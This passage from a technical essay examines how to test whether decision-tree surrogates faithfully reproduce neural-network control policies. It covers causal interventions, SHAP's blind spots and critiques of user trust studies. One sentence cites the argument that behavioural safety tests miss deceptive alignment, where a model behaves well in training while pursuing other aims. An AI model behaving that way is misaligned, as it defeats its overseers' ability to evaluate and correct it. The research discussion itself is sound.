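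A tester can check a policy for the same problem by choosing a simple rule as a baseline. In mountain car, the rule could be to push in the direction of motion. If the network departs from this rule in 5% of states and the tree only reproduces the rule, the tree has 95% fidelity overall but explains none of the network's departures, so it would score zero on that 5% alone.

### Changing one variable in both policies

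Researchers who study the internal computations of networks face a similar problem when they replace parts of a network with something more readable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this field, list the fidelity of such proxies among its open problems and include causal verification among its methods. A causal test changes one thing and measures the effect. For a policy and its tree it could run as follows:

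1. Draw states from the domain of use and record both policies' actions.
2. In each state, replace the reading of one variable with its value from another recorded state and leave the other readings alone.
3. Query both policies again.
4. Check whether they responded alike, by keeping the same action or by switching from the same old action to the same new one.
5. Repeat for every variable, and for groups of variables that usually move together.

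In the two-sensor example, both policies push left when the car is rolling back on dry ground and both readings are −0.01. Changing $w$ to 0.02 makes the tree push right, while the network still pushes left, so a single query exposes the difference.

The responses can differ only if the policies disagree before the change or after it. If $D'$ is the distribution of altered states, then

$$\Pr[\text{responses differ}] \;\le\; (1 - F_D) + (1 - F_{D'}).$$

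When the policies match perfectly on $D$, the rate at which their responses differ is exactly the fidelity gap on $D'$. This causal test is therefore a fidelity test on states the tester builds deliberately. The bounds for random samples apply to it, but only for the chosen way of altering the states.

A high score can still mean little, because most changes to a single variable leave the action unchanged. If replacing a variable's value changes the network's action in 2% of states, a tree that ignores the variable matches the network's response in the other 98%. The tester should therefore also report agreement among the states where at least one policy changes its action.

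The choice of intervention also matters. Overwriting $w$ imitates a faulty sensor, whereas lowering the friction in the simulator changes both the readings and the car's movement. Chlenski and colleagues advise choosing an intervention that suits the behaviour being studied, and warn that deletions may have side effects because they produce unusual inputs. Overwriting $w$ can likewise create a combination of inputs that never otherwise occurs.

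Some popular attribution scores cannot distinguish between the two sensors. SHAP divides the credit for a decision among the inputs by measuring how the output changes as inputs become known. When an input is unknown, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* and Qian and colleagues' *ReShap* average the output over states that the network visits and that share the known inputs. On dry ground, either sensor's reading determines the other's, so each sensor gets half the credit. The network and the tree therefore get the same scores, even though the network weights the sensors 0.7 and 0.3 and the tree uses only one.

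A tester with access to the weights can also intervene inside the network. If the tree's first split checks whether the car is moving right, the tester looks for a group of neurons that encodes the car's direction. The tester then replaces their values with ones recorded while the car was moving left, and checks whether the network now acts as the tree does on its other branch. If it does, that is evidence that the network makes the same distinction internally, but each of the tree's other splits needs its own test.

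### What readers do with a surrogate

In two user studies, people worked with a tree copied from a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. In the 2025 SILVER study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning looked at game states and the tree, then worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded response times and the share of answers that matched the tree. After four trials, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on its decisions at all) to 5 (would rely on them fully). Qian and colleagues used the same design with 50 participants in 2026.

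One of the four questions in the 2026 study gives feature 2 as 6,187.5, feature 4 as 765.0 and feature 12 as 6,892.5. In the 2025 tree, each value is below its threshold (6,694.6, 2,304.7 and 14,173.3, respectively), which leads to action 7. Answering takes only these three comparisons. Knowledge of the game wouldn't help, because a neural network computes the 16 features from the screen and nobody knows what they represent. Both papers list this as a limitation.

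Participants were probably reading the earlier tree, although Qian and colleagues state that the questions refer to their new one. The new tree starts by testing feature 13, and the thresholds in their worked example are 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08, while the values in the questions run into the thousands.

In both studies the correct answer was the tree's action, not the network's. A participant could answer every question correctly even if the tree misrepresented the network each time. Someone who follows a tree without error predicts the network only as often as the tree does, and the published scores show how much that varies:

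| Study and game | Surrogate | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| SILVER, Ms. Pac-Man | Logistic regression | 82.9% |
| SILVER, Road Runner | Decision tree | 54.7% |
| ReShap, lunar lander | Decision tree | 78.0% |
| ReShap, lunar lander | Logistic regression | 73.0% |

The two lunar lander surrogates copy the same network. The tree agreed with the network more often but earned only 45.6% of its reward, while the regression earned 198.4%. The SILVER surrogates also had very few labelled states to learn from, because the method picks only one near the boundary between each pair of actions. That gives 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man's nine actions and 153 for Road Runner's 18.

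The SILVER study concludes that its method enhances users' trust. The rating it describes covers only the tree, so it cannot show by itself that people came to trust the network more, or that they should. Qian and colleagues chart their ratings but give no average in the text. Both papers also describe a task in which people watch paired clips of the network and the surrogate playing and rate their trust in each. Such clips might show differences in play, but neither paper describes showing participants a state where the tree and the network choose different actions, or telling them how often this happens.

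We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether people would trust a surrogate less where it is wrong. A study could test this by showing half the participants examples of the tree's failures, then asking all of them to predict the network's action, including in states where the tree is known to differ. Useful explanations would make people more doubtful in states where the tree fails without making them less confident elsewhere.

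### How much agreement a user needs

A user who relies on the tree only within a tested domain can reasonably ignore the network's reasons, because two mechanisms that always act the same way in that domain have the same consequences there. If the certificate covers every state the user will ask about, including states with altered readings, the tree's answers are as reliable as the certificate. Behaviour can also be a better guide than internals to what a model relies on. In the language-model study, attention patterns agreed closely but predicted almost nothing about attributions, whereas deleting sentences and watching the output revealed the differences without access to the models' internals.

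The reason to compare mechanisms is to learn how the network would act in states outside that domain. Matches on dry ground don't show which sensor the network would follow on ice, and the separation theorem shows that every test confined to a certification sample has the same limitation. Someone who knows the weights 0.7 and 0.3 can work out the network's response to any amount of slip without testing it. For example, when the car slides back, the network pushes right if the wheels turn forwards more than 7/3 times as fast as the car slides. Barez and colleagues argue similarly that behavioural measures of AI safety are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. They add that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for such failures either.

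The calculation for ice works because the two weights are the network's complete rule. A partial match of mechanism guarantees much less. Friedman and colleagues' simplified models kept most of the original's mechanism and still diverged from it on unfamiliar strings. For a network with thousands of neurons, showing that a tree shares every part of the mechanism that matters on ice would be about as hard as proving that the two policies agree there.

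If the user can name the change in advance, they can test whether the tree still matches the network under that change without knowing the network's reasons. For an unforeseen change, matching actions on familiar states are not enough to trust the tree, and a partly matching mechanism provides only a hypothesis to test once the change is known.
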